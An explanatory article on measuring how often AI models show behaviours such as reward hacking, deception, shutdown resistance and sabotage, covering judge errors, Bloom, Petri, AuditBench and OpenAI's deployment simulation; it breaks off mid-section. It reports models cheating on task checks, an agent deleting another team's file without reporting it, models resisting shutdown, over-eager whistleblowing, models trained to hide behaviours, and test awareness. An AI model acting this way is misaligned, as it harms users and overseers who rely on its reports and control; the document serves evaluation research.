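# Measuring how often an AI model shows a behaviour when the true rate is unknown

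## What a behaviour rate is and why the true one is unknown

A behaviour rate is the share of cases in which an AI model does a particular thing, such as deceiving its user, cheating on a task or resisting shutdown. AI companies, government institutes and independent testers publish such rates for language models (the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude) and for agents, which are language models that can also run programs, edit files or send email for a user. To get a rate, an evaluator puts the model being tested, called the target model, into a number of scenarios. A scenario is a test situation, including the model's standing instructions, the user's messages and any tools. The evaluator keeps a full record of each interaction, called a transcript, and counts the transcripts that show the behaviour.

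A recent example comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, which is roughly cheating, where an agent passes a task's checks without doing what the task was for. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest figure was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one incident Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and filed no report.

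The 0.8% describes what GPT-6.2 Astra did in Gray Swan's 25 scenarios. A company considering using the model would like the figure to describe the model itself, much as a failure rate describes a machine part, but the figure alone doesn't support that reading.

### Prevalence

The quantity such a company wants is the prevalence of the behaviour: the share of interactions, drawn from a stated population, in which the behaviour really occurs. Two kinds of averaging go into it. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same model in the same situation may cheat on one run and not on the next. For each situation x there is therefore a probability, P(behaviour | x). Situations also differ from one another, so prevalence is the average of those probabilities over the population:

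r = E over x of P(behaviour | x) = Σ D(x) · P(behaviour | x)

Here D(x) is the share of the population that situation x makes up. An evaluator can estimate P(behaviour | x) precisely by running the model in situation x many times, but more runs won't reveal D(x), which depends on how people use the model. The rate r is undefined until someone specifies D.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of situations where it is under pressure (a deadline it can't meet, say, or a threat to replace it) and in 0.1% of ordinary ones. A test suite that mixes the two kinds evenly gives

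0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 0.1% ≈ 20%

If only one situation in a thousand involves pressure, the same model gives

0.001 × 40% + 0.999 × 0.1% ≈ 0.14%

The two figures differ by a factor of more than 140, and both are correct. In the second mix, only one case in a thousand is pressured, but these cases account for over a quarter of all the misbehaviour. An evaluator who instead estimated that one case in a hundred is pressured would therefore report a rate of about 0.5%.

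Real test suites show the same dependence, though less starkly. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports results by scenario for 12 models, each tested on two versions of every scenario. In a scenario about allocating healthcare resources, 25.0% of runs counted as misconduct, compared with 83.3% in one with an education assistant. A suite with more scenarios like the second would have produced a higher average for the same models. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how far an agent's choices shift once messages start to pressure it. The agent has a permitted tool that always returns an error and another tool that the rules forbid.

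The wording of a prompt is part of the situation too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instruction against it. The rate also depends on the denominator. Without any such instruction, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheated passes therefore made up 37.1% of all passes, or about 15% of all attempts. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with two earlier audits, one by the US standards agency NIST that found cheating in 0.3% of logs and one that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Some of that gap is probably real, since the audits may well have covered other models and been less thorough, but the 0.3% is not directly comparable with the 37.1% because it is a share of logs rather than passes.

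Some published rates come with a description of the population they cover. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked at 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. *Wink* (2026) describes running classifiers for coding agent misbehaviour on a tenth of a day's real traffic, about 8,000 sessions. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that one kind of reward hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. They also list what they left out, including business accounts, conversations with file attachments and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so readers can see that the rate doesn't cover Codex.

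Gray Swan's figure is also a rate over a population, though an artificial one. A plain mean over 25 scenarios gives each a weight of 1/25, regardless of how often, if ever, its situation comes up in real offices. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% around the 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Whatever method Gray Swan used to calculate that interval, it can't include the uncertainty about how well the 25 scenarios represent actual work.

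### Three unknowns

The first reason the true rate is unknown is that testers don't fully know what situations the model will be used in. No record of them exists before release, and afterwards only the developer can see most of the record. Conversations with earlier models are some guide, but people may bring new kinds of task to a new model. Outside testers usually have to invent their scenarios.

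It can also be uncertain whether a given transcript shows the behaviour, even when the population is perfectly known. Williams and colleagues based their rate of 35.2 per 100,000 on real conversations, but they used another language model to judge them, and they note that their measuring procedures "have been validated but may be imperfect".

A model may also act differently in a test than in use. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and a model that behaves well because of it would produce a low rate that is accurate only for tests. In terms of the formula, P(behaviour | x) for the scenario then differs from P(behaviour | x) for the real situation that the scenario imitates.

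Progress on one of these problems does little to solve the others. An evaluator could read every transcript correctly but have tested the wrong scenarios, or could misread transcripts from a perfect sample of real conversations.

### Why reference labels are scarce

An evaluator could address the second unknown by checking any measuring method against transcripts with reference labels, which are verdicts that everyone trusts as correct, usually after careful human review. Very few such transcripts exist for many of the behaviours people worry about.

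Rarity is part of the reason. At 35.2 cases per 100,000, a reviewer would have to read about 2,800 randomly chosen conversations, on average, to find one example. At five minutes each, that is around six weeks of full-time work for one positive label, and estimating a judge's errors takes dozens of them. Agent transcripts are also long and technical, so the reviewer often has to be an expert.

Evaluators can build scenarios that bring the behaviour out more often, but the resulting rate is then less informative about ordinary use. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied what they call unsanctioned behaviour, such as an AI assistant suppressing a message that recommends switching it off. Their first test environments typically produced no cases, so they reworked the environments until cases appeared, then collected 628,653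 samples from 23 models. They say it is unclear how well results from environments tuned in this way carry over to more natural settings. The extra cases still help with studying the behaviour and with checking whatever reads the transcripts.

Whether a false statement is a lie also depends on what the speaker believed and intended, and both are hard to establish for a language model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they could confidently label as strategic deception, by which they mean a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. In one of their examples, a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice misleads her reliably, but it is probably carrying out a trained response, not trying to make her believe anything. Many test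 scenarios get a model to deceive by placing it in a story, and Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether the model then intends to deceive or is following an instruction to play a deceiver. They add that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts its usual answers may be honest.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar problem in an environment where the target model reviews test transcripts from copies of itself for reward hacking. The unsanctioned act is recommending release despite the reward hacking. Rates were high, but the researchers found that many models had not read all the transcripts. A reviewer who labelled only the final recommendation would have recorded a cover-up when the model may only have been careless.

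Some evaluators avoid the problem by leaving intent out of the definition. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an unintended shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, without necessarily implying deceptive intent. This makes labelling easier, but it changes what the rate measures, because honest misunderstandings of the rules now count. Under the monitor instructions in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), by contrast, a false statement is not automatically deceptive, and the monitor must find no deception if a plausible innocent explanation remains. The two kinds of rule could give very different rates on the same thousand transcripts, even with no labelling errors.

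Some behaviours are concrete enough to detect without a reader. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants a loophole in a set of coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses it. This seems about as close to a true label as the field gets. But the program only detects use of the planted loophole, so somebody would still have to notice any other cheating. It is also hard to see how to design a task that would let a program detect flattery in the same way.

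For most behaviours, no reference figure exists. In *Bloom*, which describes Anthropic's tool for generating behavioural tests, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) call this the "absence of ground truth" and write that "we generally don't know how prevalent any given behavior actually is".

### Judges and their errors

Since people can't read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, evaluators mostly use a language model, called a judge, to read each one and decide whether, or how strongly, the behaviour is present. A judge can miss the behaviour or flag it when it is absent, and these errors are measured separately. Sensitivity is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the judge flags, and specificity is the share without it that the judge leaves unflagged. The table below gives an invented example with 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 really show the behaviour.

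| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 90 | 495 |
| Judge does not flag it | 10 | 9,405 |
| Share the judge gets right | 90% (sensitivity) | 95% (specificity) |

The judge flags 585 transcripts in all, so an evaluator who just counts flags reports a rate of 5.85% when the true rate is 1%, even though both percentages look respectable. Roughly 85% of the flags are false alarms, and that share is higher for rarer behaviours. The transcripts without the behaviour are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces far more flags than the real cases do.

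In its work on cheating, AISI revised its judge several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating examples that staff had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. AISI presents the resulting rates as lower bounds because the judge may have overlooked some cases. That is reasonable if there are very few false alarms. It would be wrong for a judge like the one in the table, whose false alarms outnumber its misses by about fifty to one, making the measured rate far too high.

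Sensitivity and specificity are shares of transcripts whose true status is known, so estimating them directly requires reference labels. These are easiest to get for clear cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a judge with human review on programming tasks and found the judge highly effective at detecting reward hacking in unambiguous cases. A judge would probably do worse on ambiguous cases, which may be the majority for a behaviour like deception.

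Evaluators disagree about which part of the problem to tackle. Some generate large numbers of scenarios and trust the resulting rates to the extent that they separate ordinary models from ones deliberately made to misbehave. Others replay real users' conversations with a new model, so at least the conversations come from real use. Others take a more statistical approach, estimating the judge's errors from a small set of transcripts labelled by people and correcting the rate accordingly. Some researchers hold that a rate reflects the test as much as the model, and prefer to measure how the behaviour changes when the situation does.

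## The case for generated scenarios checked by comparison

Evaluators who don't know the true rate can still check a measuring method. They can deliberately build a model that misbehaves and see whether its measured rate is higher than an ordinary model's. They can also compare the judge's scores with their own reading of the same transcripts, or repeat the whole measurement to see whether the result changes. Supporters of generated scenarios argue that a method that passes these checks is worth using now, even though nobody knows how far its percentages are from the true rates.

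Much of what developers want to know is comparative, such as whether a new model flatters users more than the old one did, or whether a change in training made sabotage rarer. A test that misstates the true rate can still answer these questions, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high can still show whether its owner has lost weight. Generated tests are also quick to make. Gupta and colleagues built test suites for four behaviours in a few days, and evaluators can write new scenarios whenever the old ones become too easy or end up in a model's training data. Anthropic described its first results with an earlier tool, Petri, as "both very provisional and extremely valuable", because it is difficult to make progress on a problem that nobody can measure.

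### Petri for exploring, Bloom for measuring

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 as an open-source tool for finding out what a model might do wrong. A researcher writes seed instructions, which are short descriptions of situations to try. A language model called the auditor acts out each situation with the target model, playing the user and inventing the output of any tools. The auditor can rewind the conversation to try a different approach, and it can write the opening words of the target model's reply. A judge then scores the transcript on many qualities, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and researchers read the most worrying transcripts.

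In a first trial, Anthropic used 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Several models tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional companies they worked for, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Few researchers would have thought to test for that. But the researchers couldn't use the trial to estimate how common the behaviour is in general, because they had picked the 111 instructions to cover many kinds of misbehaviour.

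For the next step, the researcher names one behaviour, and Bloom writes many scenarios around it and counts how often it appears. Bloom leaves out the rewinding and the pre-written replies, so each conversation runs straight through. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported in May that the nonprofit Meridian Labs had taken over Petri. Its *Petri Bloom* is a version of Bloom that runs on Petri. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so tests of this kind already contribute to published claims about how safe a model is.

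### From a description to a percentage

Bloom starts from a seed, which here means a configuration file for a whole test suite. The file contains a description of the behaviour, any example transcripts, and settings such as which models to use and how long a conversation may run. Bloom then runs four stages.

1. Understanding: a model reads the description and examples, then writes out what the behaviour is, how it might show itself and why it matters. Later stages reuse this text, partly so that the models running the test don't refuse to take part.
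2. Ideation: a model writes the scenarios. Each one specifies the situation, the simulated user, the target model's standing instructions and any tools, along with an example of how the behaviour might appear.
3. Rollout: a model acts out each scenario with the target model, making up the user's messages and the tool results as it goes. It is trying to bring the behaviour out, and it stops when it thinks it has succeeded or when it reaches the maximum number of turns.
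4. Judgment: a judge gives each transcript a score from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. It can also score other qualities, such as how realistic the scenario was. A further model, the meta-judge, writes a report on the whole suite.

The elicitation rate is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues published rates for four behaviours in 16 models. They used three suites of 100 transcripts for each model and behaviour, and Claude Opus 4.1 ran every stage. In the self-preservation suite, the target model had five turns in a simulated workplace where it faced shutdown or replacement. According to the chart Anthropic published with the tool, Claude Opus 4.1 resisted in 85% of transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 87% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 10%.

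The 85% figure for Opus 4.1's resistance to shutdown does not estimate how often it resists in ordinary use. Hardly any users threaten to shut it down, and every scenario in the suite was an attempt to make it resist. The sabotage suite is even further from ordinary use, because the target model was instructed to carry out a hidden harmful task. Gupta and colleagues say they wanted to measure whether models can and will sabotage when told to, not how often they do so unprompted.

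### Models built to misbehave

To check that Bloom's rates respond to real differences, Gupta and colleagues used model organisms, which are models that researchers have prompted or trained to show a known behaviour. They made ten, each by instructing an ordinary Claude model to behave oddly, for example by defending the dignity of inanimate objects. They hid the instruction from both the rollout model and the judge. For each behaviour, they ran 50 scenarios on the organism and 50 on the same model without the instruction, and did this three times. They also ran everything both with and without example transcripts, and the results differed little.

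Bloom distinguished the organism from its baseline in nine of the ten cases. The table gives approximate elicitation rates for four of them, taken from Anthropic's chart.

| Behaviour | Ordinary model | Model organism |
|---|---|---|
| Defending inanimate objects | about 0% | 68–72% |
| Deferring to users who are wrong | about 0% | 43–45% |
| Hard-coding answers to pass a coding test | 39% | 86–87% |
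| Self-promotion (with example transcripts) | 65% | 57% |

The comparison failed for one behaviour, self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the ordinary model really did promote itself about as much as the organism, which left no gap to detect. They may well be right, but a judge that mistakes ordinary confidence for self-promotion could have produced the same figures. The comparison couldn't distinguish the two explanations, so people had to read the transcripts. The same doubt applies to the 39% rate of hard-coding in the ordinary model. The organism's higher rate shows that the measurement responds to the behaviour, but some of the 39% could still be false alarms.

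The test was also easier than a real audit in two ways. The researchers used the same description, word for word, to instruct each organism and to specify what Bloom should look for, whereas a model that picks up a bad habit in training won't match anyone's wording so closely. They also normally used Claude Sonnet 4 as the ordinary model, but switched to Sonnet 3.7 where they knew that Sonnet 4 already had the oddity. That is a sensible way to test whether Bloom can detect a gap, but it selects for pairs with wide gaps.

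No one knows the true rate for an organism either. One of the ten was instructed never to voice worry about AI safety when the user claimed to be an Anthropic researcher. The meta-judge reported that 24% of this organism's transcripts scored 7 to 9 and 60% scored 1 to 3. The low scores may mean that the model often ignored its instruction, that many scenarios had no such user, or that the judge missed what happened. The evaluator has good reason to expect a higher rate from an organism than from the baseline, but doesn't know how much higher.

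That matters because a poor judge can pass the test easily. Suppose a judge flags 80% of transcripts that show the behaviour and 20% of those that don't. An organism that misbehaves 90% of the time and an ordinary model that does so 5% of the time would get these rates:

organism: 0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 20% = 74%

ordinary model: 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

The judge's reported rates for the two models differ by 51 points, but its rate for the ordinary model is almost five times the true one. If two ordinary models had true rates of 3% and 6%, the judge would report 21.8% and 23.6%, and 300 transcripts per model would usually be too few to distinguish that difference from chance. Separating extremes is therefore weak evidence that the judge is accurate in the middle, where most comparisons between released models fall.

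### Trained organisms and matched controls

Instructing a model to show a behaviour is a shallow way to make a model organism, because the behaviour disappears when the instruction is removed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead trained 56 models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to show one of 14 behaviours each. The behaviours included flattery, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from fictional documents describing it. All then had further training to stop them from admitting to it.

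To measure how strongly each model showed its behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 scenarios, had the model respond, and used another language model to score the responses on a ten-point scale. They defined strength as the share of scenarios that scored 5 or more. All 56 models scored above the untrained Llama, and the researchers describe them as "well above" it.

This check is larger and more varied than the one on the ten prompted organisms, but its scenarios came from a modified version of the pipeline that produced the sample conversations. Even the models that learned from documents saw 1,000 of those conversations in the later round of training. The measure therefore confirms that the training worked, which is what Sheshadri and colleagues used it for, but it is weaker evidence that such a pipeline would find a behaviour nobody had planted. They also warn that models with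 one narrow, deliberately trained behaviour may be easier to audit than models in which a problem arose more diffusely.

The AuditBench figures are not comparable with Bloom's, because a transcript that scores 5 or 6 counts towards only one of them. AuditBench also uses only scenarios in which the behaviour should appear, which makes sense for measuring strength but moves the figure further from prevalence. One of its behaviours is giving nothing but praise to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. If a model did this in 90% of conversations with such researchers, and they made up one user in 10,000, the model would score 90% on a suite like AuditBench's, but the behaviour's prevalence would be 0.009%.

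Another kind of comparison keeps the target model the same and changes the scenario. Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, describe a system that alters text games to encourage a chosen behaviour, for instance by adding an opponent who trusts the player's promises. They tested five models on 204 altered games covering six behaviours, including deception, betrayal and sabotage. The models attempted the chosen behaviour in 45.2% of episodes on average. But in games with a matched, unaltered version, the alterations raised the attempt rate by only 10.9% on average.

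So most of the attempts would probably have happened without the added temptations. Players had instructions to "play to win the game", and bluffing an opponent is a normal way to win one. The matched games, which require only some extra runs, make it doubtful that the temptations had a strong effect or that the models are unusually deceitful, though a reader who saw only the 45.2% might conclude either. Organisms can't provide this information, because they show whether a test can detect a behaviour, not how much of it the test itself produces.

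### Agreement with human readers

Bloom's rates also depend on its judge. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 language models score the same transcripts. They compared each model's scores with the human ones using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both put the transcripts in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. GPT-5 reached 0.47 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.23, according to Anthropic's chart. However, the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes that the Claude models made, which put the other models at a disadvantage.

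A correlation of 0.86 is high for a task like this, but it is imprecise because 40 transcripts give a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The 12 behaviours have about three transcripts each on average, too few to tell whether the judge is reliable on any particular behaviour.

A more basic problem is that correlation does not detect the kind of error that changes a rate. In the invented example below, the judge is too harsh and gives every transcript two points more than a careful human reader does.

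| Transcript | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 8 |
| E | 8 | 10 |
| Share scoring 7 or more | 20% | 60% |

The judge and the human put the five transcripts in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1, yet the judge's rate is three times the human's. The effect of a two-point scoring error on the rate depends on how many of a model's transcripts lie just below the threshold, so it can differ from model to model.

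Gupta and colleagues partly checked for this. They sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10) and found that Opus 4.1 agreed with them best at the two ends. They saw no systematic pattern in the few cases where one side gave a low score and the other a high one. Some of those transcripts were very technical and others were borderline examples of the behaviour. This is more useful evidence for a threshold of 7 than the correlation is, though it rests on the same 40 transcripts. The scale has also changed since. In Meridian Labs' version, a model writes a new scoring guide for each behaviour, with a single description covering scores from 5 to 7. A threshold of 7 would split that band, so the guide would give the judge little help in deciding whether a transcript scores 6 and doesn't count or scores 7 and does.

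*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides a check from outside Anthropic. Petrova and Burden work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, and used Bloom's first two stages to help write 904 scenarios. They then ran and judged the conversations with their own system, which scores them from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Five people rated each of 50 transcripts. The Spearman correlation between the human scores and those of the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was 0.75, and the judge came within one point of the average human score 84% of the time. But when the researchers sorted the scores into pass, borderline and fail, the humans and the judge agreed on only 70% of transcripts.

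That 70% is probably lower than it would be for the whole set, because Petrova and Burden deliberately took 30 of the 50 transcripts from the borderline range, where the human raters also disagreed most with one another. Another of their results is harder to explain by this sampling. Each scenario came with a list of specific faults, and both the judge and the raters marked which ones the target model had committed. Their agreement had an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. So the judge and the humans often agreed that a transcript was bad but disagreed about what was wrong with it. This may have little effect on an overall safety score, but it is a serious problem when measuring the rate of one particular behaviour.

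### Repeating the measurement

Bloom's results are fairly stable when nothing in the seed changes. Gupta and colleagues had judge models score each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models almost never changed their scores, but GPT-5 often did. When they ran each scenario five times, some scenarios consistently produced the behaviour, some consistently didn't, and others gave mixed results. These variations largely averaged out over a whole suite, and most elicitation rates differed little between repetitions. The rate for self-preservation varied more in one set of runs that used GPT-5 as the evaluator.

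A useful measurement needs this kind of stability, but a judge that makes the same mistake every time would also look stable. Checking whether a different method gives the same answer is more informative. Gupta and colleagues did this for self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour its own work when it should be a neutral judge. Anthropic had already measured this bias in four Claude models with another method, and Bloom ranked the four in the same order, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. The two methods were not fully independent, because the researchers had given Bloom four example transcripts modelled on the earlier test. Bloom also produced a new finding, that Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it had more room to reason, mainly because it identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry.

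The researchers then varied one setting at a time and ranked the four models at each value. They summarised the agreement between rankings with a statistic called Kendall's W. For m rankings of n models,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is found by adding up each model's ranks, subtracting the average total, squaring the differences and summing them. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model ends up with the same total. It was 0.66 when the researchers varied the number of example transcripts from none to four, and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation. It fell to 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluator model reasoned. They describe the rankings as "mostly robust" to the number of examples and the length.

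That description is too generous, because Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate in nearly every setting, which alone is enough to produce a high W. If one of four models always has the lowest rate and the other three are in random order, W averages 0.6 + 0.4/m across m settings. That is 0.68 for the five numbers of examples and 0.70 for the four conversation lengths, both slightly higher than the observed values. The experiment supports the claim that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the four, but it gives no evidence of a stable order among Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.

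Even Sonnet 4.5's rank is less certain than Anthropic suggests when it writes that the model shows the least bias however these options are set. If one of four models always had the lowest bias score, with no ties, W would be at least 0.6. W was only 0.38 across the different amounts of evaluator reasoning, so another model must have scored as low as Sonnet 4.5 or lower for at least one of those amounts, unless the researchers calculated W from other scores.

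### Why an elicitation rate is not a prevalence

An elicitation rate is an average over situations, as prevalence is:

e = Σ Q(x) · P(score ≥ 7 | x)

But the weight Q(x) is scenario x's share of the test suite, not its share of real use, so the model that writes the scenarios determines it. The probability is the chance that a judge gives a high score after another model has spent several turns trying to elicit the behaviour, whereas prevalence uses the chance that the behaviour actually occurs.

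Gupta and colleagues showed how much Q depends on the writer. They asked several models to write 100 questions each for a test of political bias. GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions, Grok 4 wrote many more with a Democratic slant than the others did, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote questions that were more charged in both directions when it was given two politically charged examples. A target model that shows bias only on charged questions would look fair in GPT-5's test and biased in some of the others. Scenario-writers can also miss the behaviour altogether. Anthropic reported that 88% of the evaluations written by an earlier test-writing agent measured what they should.

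The model that conducts the conversation also affects the score. For three of the organisms, the researchers kept the scenarios and the judge fixed and had four models conduct the rollouts. One organism had instructions to become more and more cheerful during a conversation. Its average score was about six points above the baseline's with most rollout models, but only one point above with GPT-5. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the instructions hardly worked.

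The permitted length of the conversation has an effect too. If the rollout ends as soon as the behaviour appears, one appearance in any turn is enough for the transcript to count. With a constant chance p of the behaviour in each turn, the rate after up to n turns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 5% chance of showing a behaviour on each turn, the chance that it does so at least once is 5% in one turn, 23% in five turns and 72% in 25. Meridian Labs' version allows 15 turns by default, which would give 54%. All of these figures are correct, so a rate is close to meaningless unless the number of turns is reported with it.

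Real conversations don't follow the formula, so a rate measured at one length can't easily be converted to another. Gupta and colleagues found that self-preferential bias tended to fall when conversations ran past a single turn, because the target model could take back its first, biased answer. Stopping early can hide such corrections. In runs with a limit of 25 turns, the rollout model ended 45% of conversations early because it judged that it had already succeeded, so we can't know what the target model would have said next.

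The measured score also rises when the evaluator makes more attempts at each scenario. *BLOOM-WILT*, a later project that uses Bloom's pipeline, reports results for one model and one behaviour over 100 fixed scenarios. The average score was 23.5% of the maximum with one conversation per scenario, and 51.0% when the evaluator kept the highest-scoring of several.

### Comparing like with like

The people who build these tools accept most of this. Gupta and colleagues say that anyone who reports a Bloom result should always cite its seed, so that others can see which settings produced the result and repeat the test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) says that absolute scores depend on how many of the seed instructions could plausibly bring out a given behaviour, and calls that number "largely arbitrary". On this view, the scores are useful for comparing models that have taken the same test.

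Bloom writes new scenarios each time it runs, even from the same seed, so citing the seed is of limited help. Meridian Labs' version lets an evaluator save the scenarios and reuse them for a closer comparison. The conversations will still differ, because the rollout model reacts to what each target model says. Bloom can give every target model identical wording only if the test is a single question and answer, and many of the behaviours that worry people take longer than that to appear.

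Another precaution is to use several evaluators. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic ran 181 seed instructions on each target model with two different auditors, and had three judges from different companies score every transcript. This produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per model, so no single auditor or judge determines the result. Averaging over judges reduces the effect of one judge's peculiarities, but it does not correct mistakes that all three share.

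With these precautions, large differences between models are hard to dismiss. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted shutdown in 10% of Bloom's transcripts and Opus 4.1 in 85%. A judge would have to treat the two models very differently to produce that gap by error alone, so it reflects a real difference in how they acted in those scenarios. It is less clear whether the difference would carry over to ordinary use, because Opus 4.5 was one of only four models in the study that repeatedly remarked that they seemed to be in a test.

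## The case for measuring on real conversations

The most direct way to learn how a model acts in ordinary use is to test it on situations from ordinary use. People who ask how often a model lies mostly want to know how often it will lie to them. An invented scenario, however realistic, is poor evidence about that because whoever invented it also decided how much weight it gets in the result. On this view, the scenarios should be a random sample of what people do with the model.

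Random sampling also removes the need to know D(x), the share of use that each situation makes up. If an evaluator draws n situations at random from real use, the estimate is just

r̂ = (number of situations in which the behaviour occurs) / n

In a random sample of real conversations, the share that shows the behaviour equals the prevalence on average, because each situation tends to appear as often in the sample as it does in use. For a rare behaviour, the standard error is roughly √(r/n), where r is the true rate and n is the number of conversations sampled. With 200,000 conversations and a true rate of 35 per 100,000, it is about 4 per 100,000.

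Evaluators also don't have to guess in advance what might go wrong. They can use the same sample to check for twenty known behaviours and for one that nobody has thought of yet, and they can improve coverage by using more computing time instead of writing more scenarios.

But an evaluator who waits for a new model's own conversations will discover a high rate of a behaviour only once it is affecting people. To avoid this, OpenAI published a method in June 2026 that uses conversations from the previous model.

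### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. Suppose OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave while people are still using GPT-5.2. It picks user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each one, it keeps only the prefix, meaning the conversation up to and including that message. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply in an environment that imitates the real product.

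An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on OpenAI's list. The researchers add anything important to the list, write instructions for a judge to detect each behaviour, and freeze those instructions. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast. After the release, they run the same judge on real GPT-5.4 conversations and compare the two rates.

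The last step makes the method unusual. After release, the developer can check whether a forecast of 15.9 cases per 100,000 replies was wrong, and by how much. An elicitation rate of 85% can't be checked this way because it describes only the test.

The judge labels only the last reply in each conversation, so the rates are per reply, and someone who has a long conversation is more likely to encounter the behaviour. The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user and the new model would influence each other over several turns. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

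### How good the forecasts were

The test used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 behaviours and used GPT-5 Thinking to judge them all. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

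A forecast should at least show correctly whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts tests, which consist of real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The tests cover nine types of harmful content, which gave 27 changes to predict over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in seven.

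That is a good result for random sampling, but three of Challenging Prompts' six wrong predictions were about extremism. Those tests found no unsafe reply from any of the models, so they predicted no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven times. The simulation's extremism rates were all below 2 per 100,000, so its three correct predictions there depend on a handful of flagged replies. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times.

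The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. Williams and colleagues measure the error as a factor, max(forecast/actual, actual/forecast), so a forecast of half or double the actual rate has an error of 2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts, one for each behaviour in each of three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

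Much of that correlation comes from how widely the behaviours' rates vary. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true in 322.3 of every 100,000 replies and remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested in 2.2 of every 100,000. Any forecast that puts the common behaviours high and the rare ones low will correlate strongly with the outcome. On the published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the correlation between forecast and outcome is about 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

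### Against the previous model's rates

Beating those old rates was the main hypothesis that the researchers had registered in advance, and the results don't support it. They scored each forecast p against the K flagged replies among N real ones with

L = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

which is lowest when p equals the real share, K/N. The simulation scored better than the old rates on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The table gives six of the behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies.

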